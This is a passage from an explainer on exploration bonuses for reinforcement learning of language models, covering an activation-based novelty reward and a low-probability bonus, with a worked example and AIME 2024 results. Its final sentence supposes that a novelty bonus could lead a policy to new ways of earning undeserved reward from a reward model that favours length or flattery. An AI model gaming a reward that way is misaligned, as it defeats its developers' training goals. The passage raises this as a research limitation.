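SFT can also cause forgetting, and it needs a teacher to demonstrate the behaviour. Without one, the developer has to make the model search more widely.

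### Bonuses for novel responses

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, reward a model for responses that differ from the others in the same group. The idea resembles the bonus for untried arms in Gemma 2's bandit games. Arms are easy to count, but two responses can use different words for the same solution, so the method compares the model's internal activations instead. It averages the activations of the last layer over a response to get a vector h, and sets

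reward = r + c·hᵀM⁻¹h, with M = λI + Σ over the group of h_j·h_jᵀ

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, c sets the size of the bonus, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The matrix M records which directions the group's vectors already cover, so a vector pointing in a direction few others share gets a larger bonus.

If seven of eight responses have the vector (1, 0), the eighth has (0, 1), and λ is 0.1, then M has 7.1 and 1.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Before multiplying by c, the bonus is 1/7.1 = 0.14 for each of the seven and 1/1.1 = 0.91 for the eighth.

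If all eight answers are wrong, the bonus gives the unusual one an advantage of +2.65 whatever the value of c, the same as a single abstention gets among seven wrong answers. The model therefore starts to search when it has no successes, but training reinforces a wrong answer because it is different.

Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this reward. On AIME 2024, the resulting model solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the ordinary GRPO model solved in 256. Across AIME and two easier test sets, it needed 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer attempts to match ordinary GRPO's pass@256. At large k, ordinary GRPO fell below the base model, while the version with the bonus matched or exceeded the base model, with only a small loss at small k. Responses from the version with the bonus were also less probable under the base model than the base model's own, whereas ordinary GRPO made responses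 more probable. These results are good evidence that the bonus led to useful solutions that the base model rarely wrote.

The evidence for the bonus in RL comes from one model, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The method also depends on how well the model's activations distinguish between solutions. In a separate test without training, Tuyls and colleagues used the same measure to select varied responses from a large pool. Strong models usually found correct answers faster this way than with random selection, but Qwen2.5-0.5B was no faster and sometimes slower.

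A simpler bonus, from He and colleagues (2025), gives extra reward to correct responses that the model was unlikely to write. On AIME 2024, it did slightly better than the activation-based bonus with up to about 64 attempts, and worse with more. Because it rewards only correct answers, it can't encourage exploration when every response in the group is wrong.

Both bonuses rely on a program that checks which unusual responses are correct. Tuyls and colleagues leave open how to encourage exploration where no such check exists. If the score came from a reward model that favoured length or flattery, a bonus for novelty could lead the policy to new ways of earning an undeserved reward.
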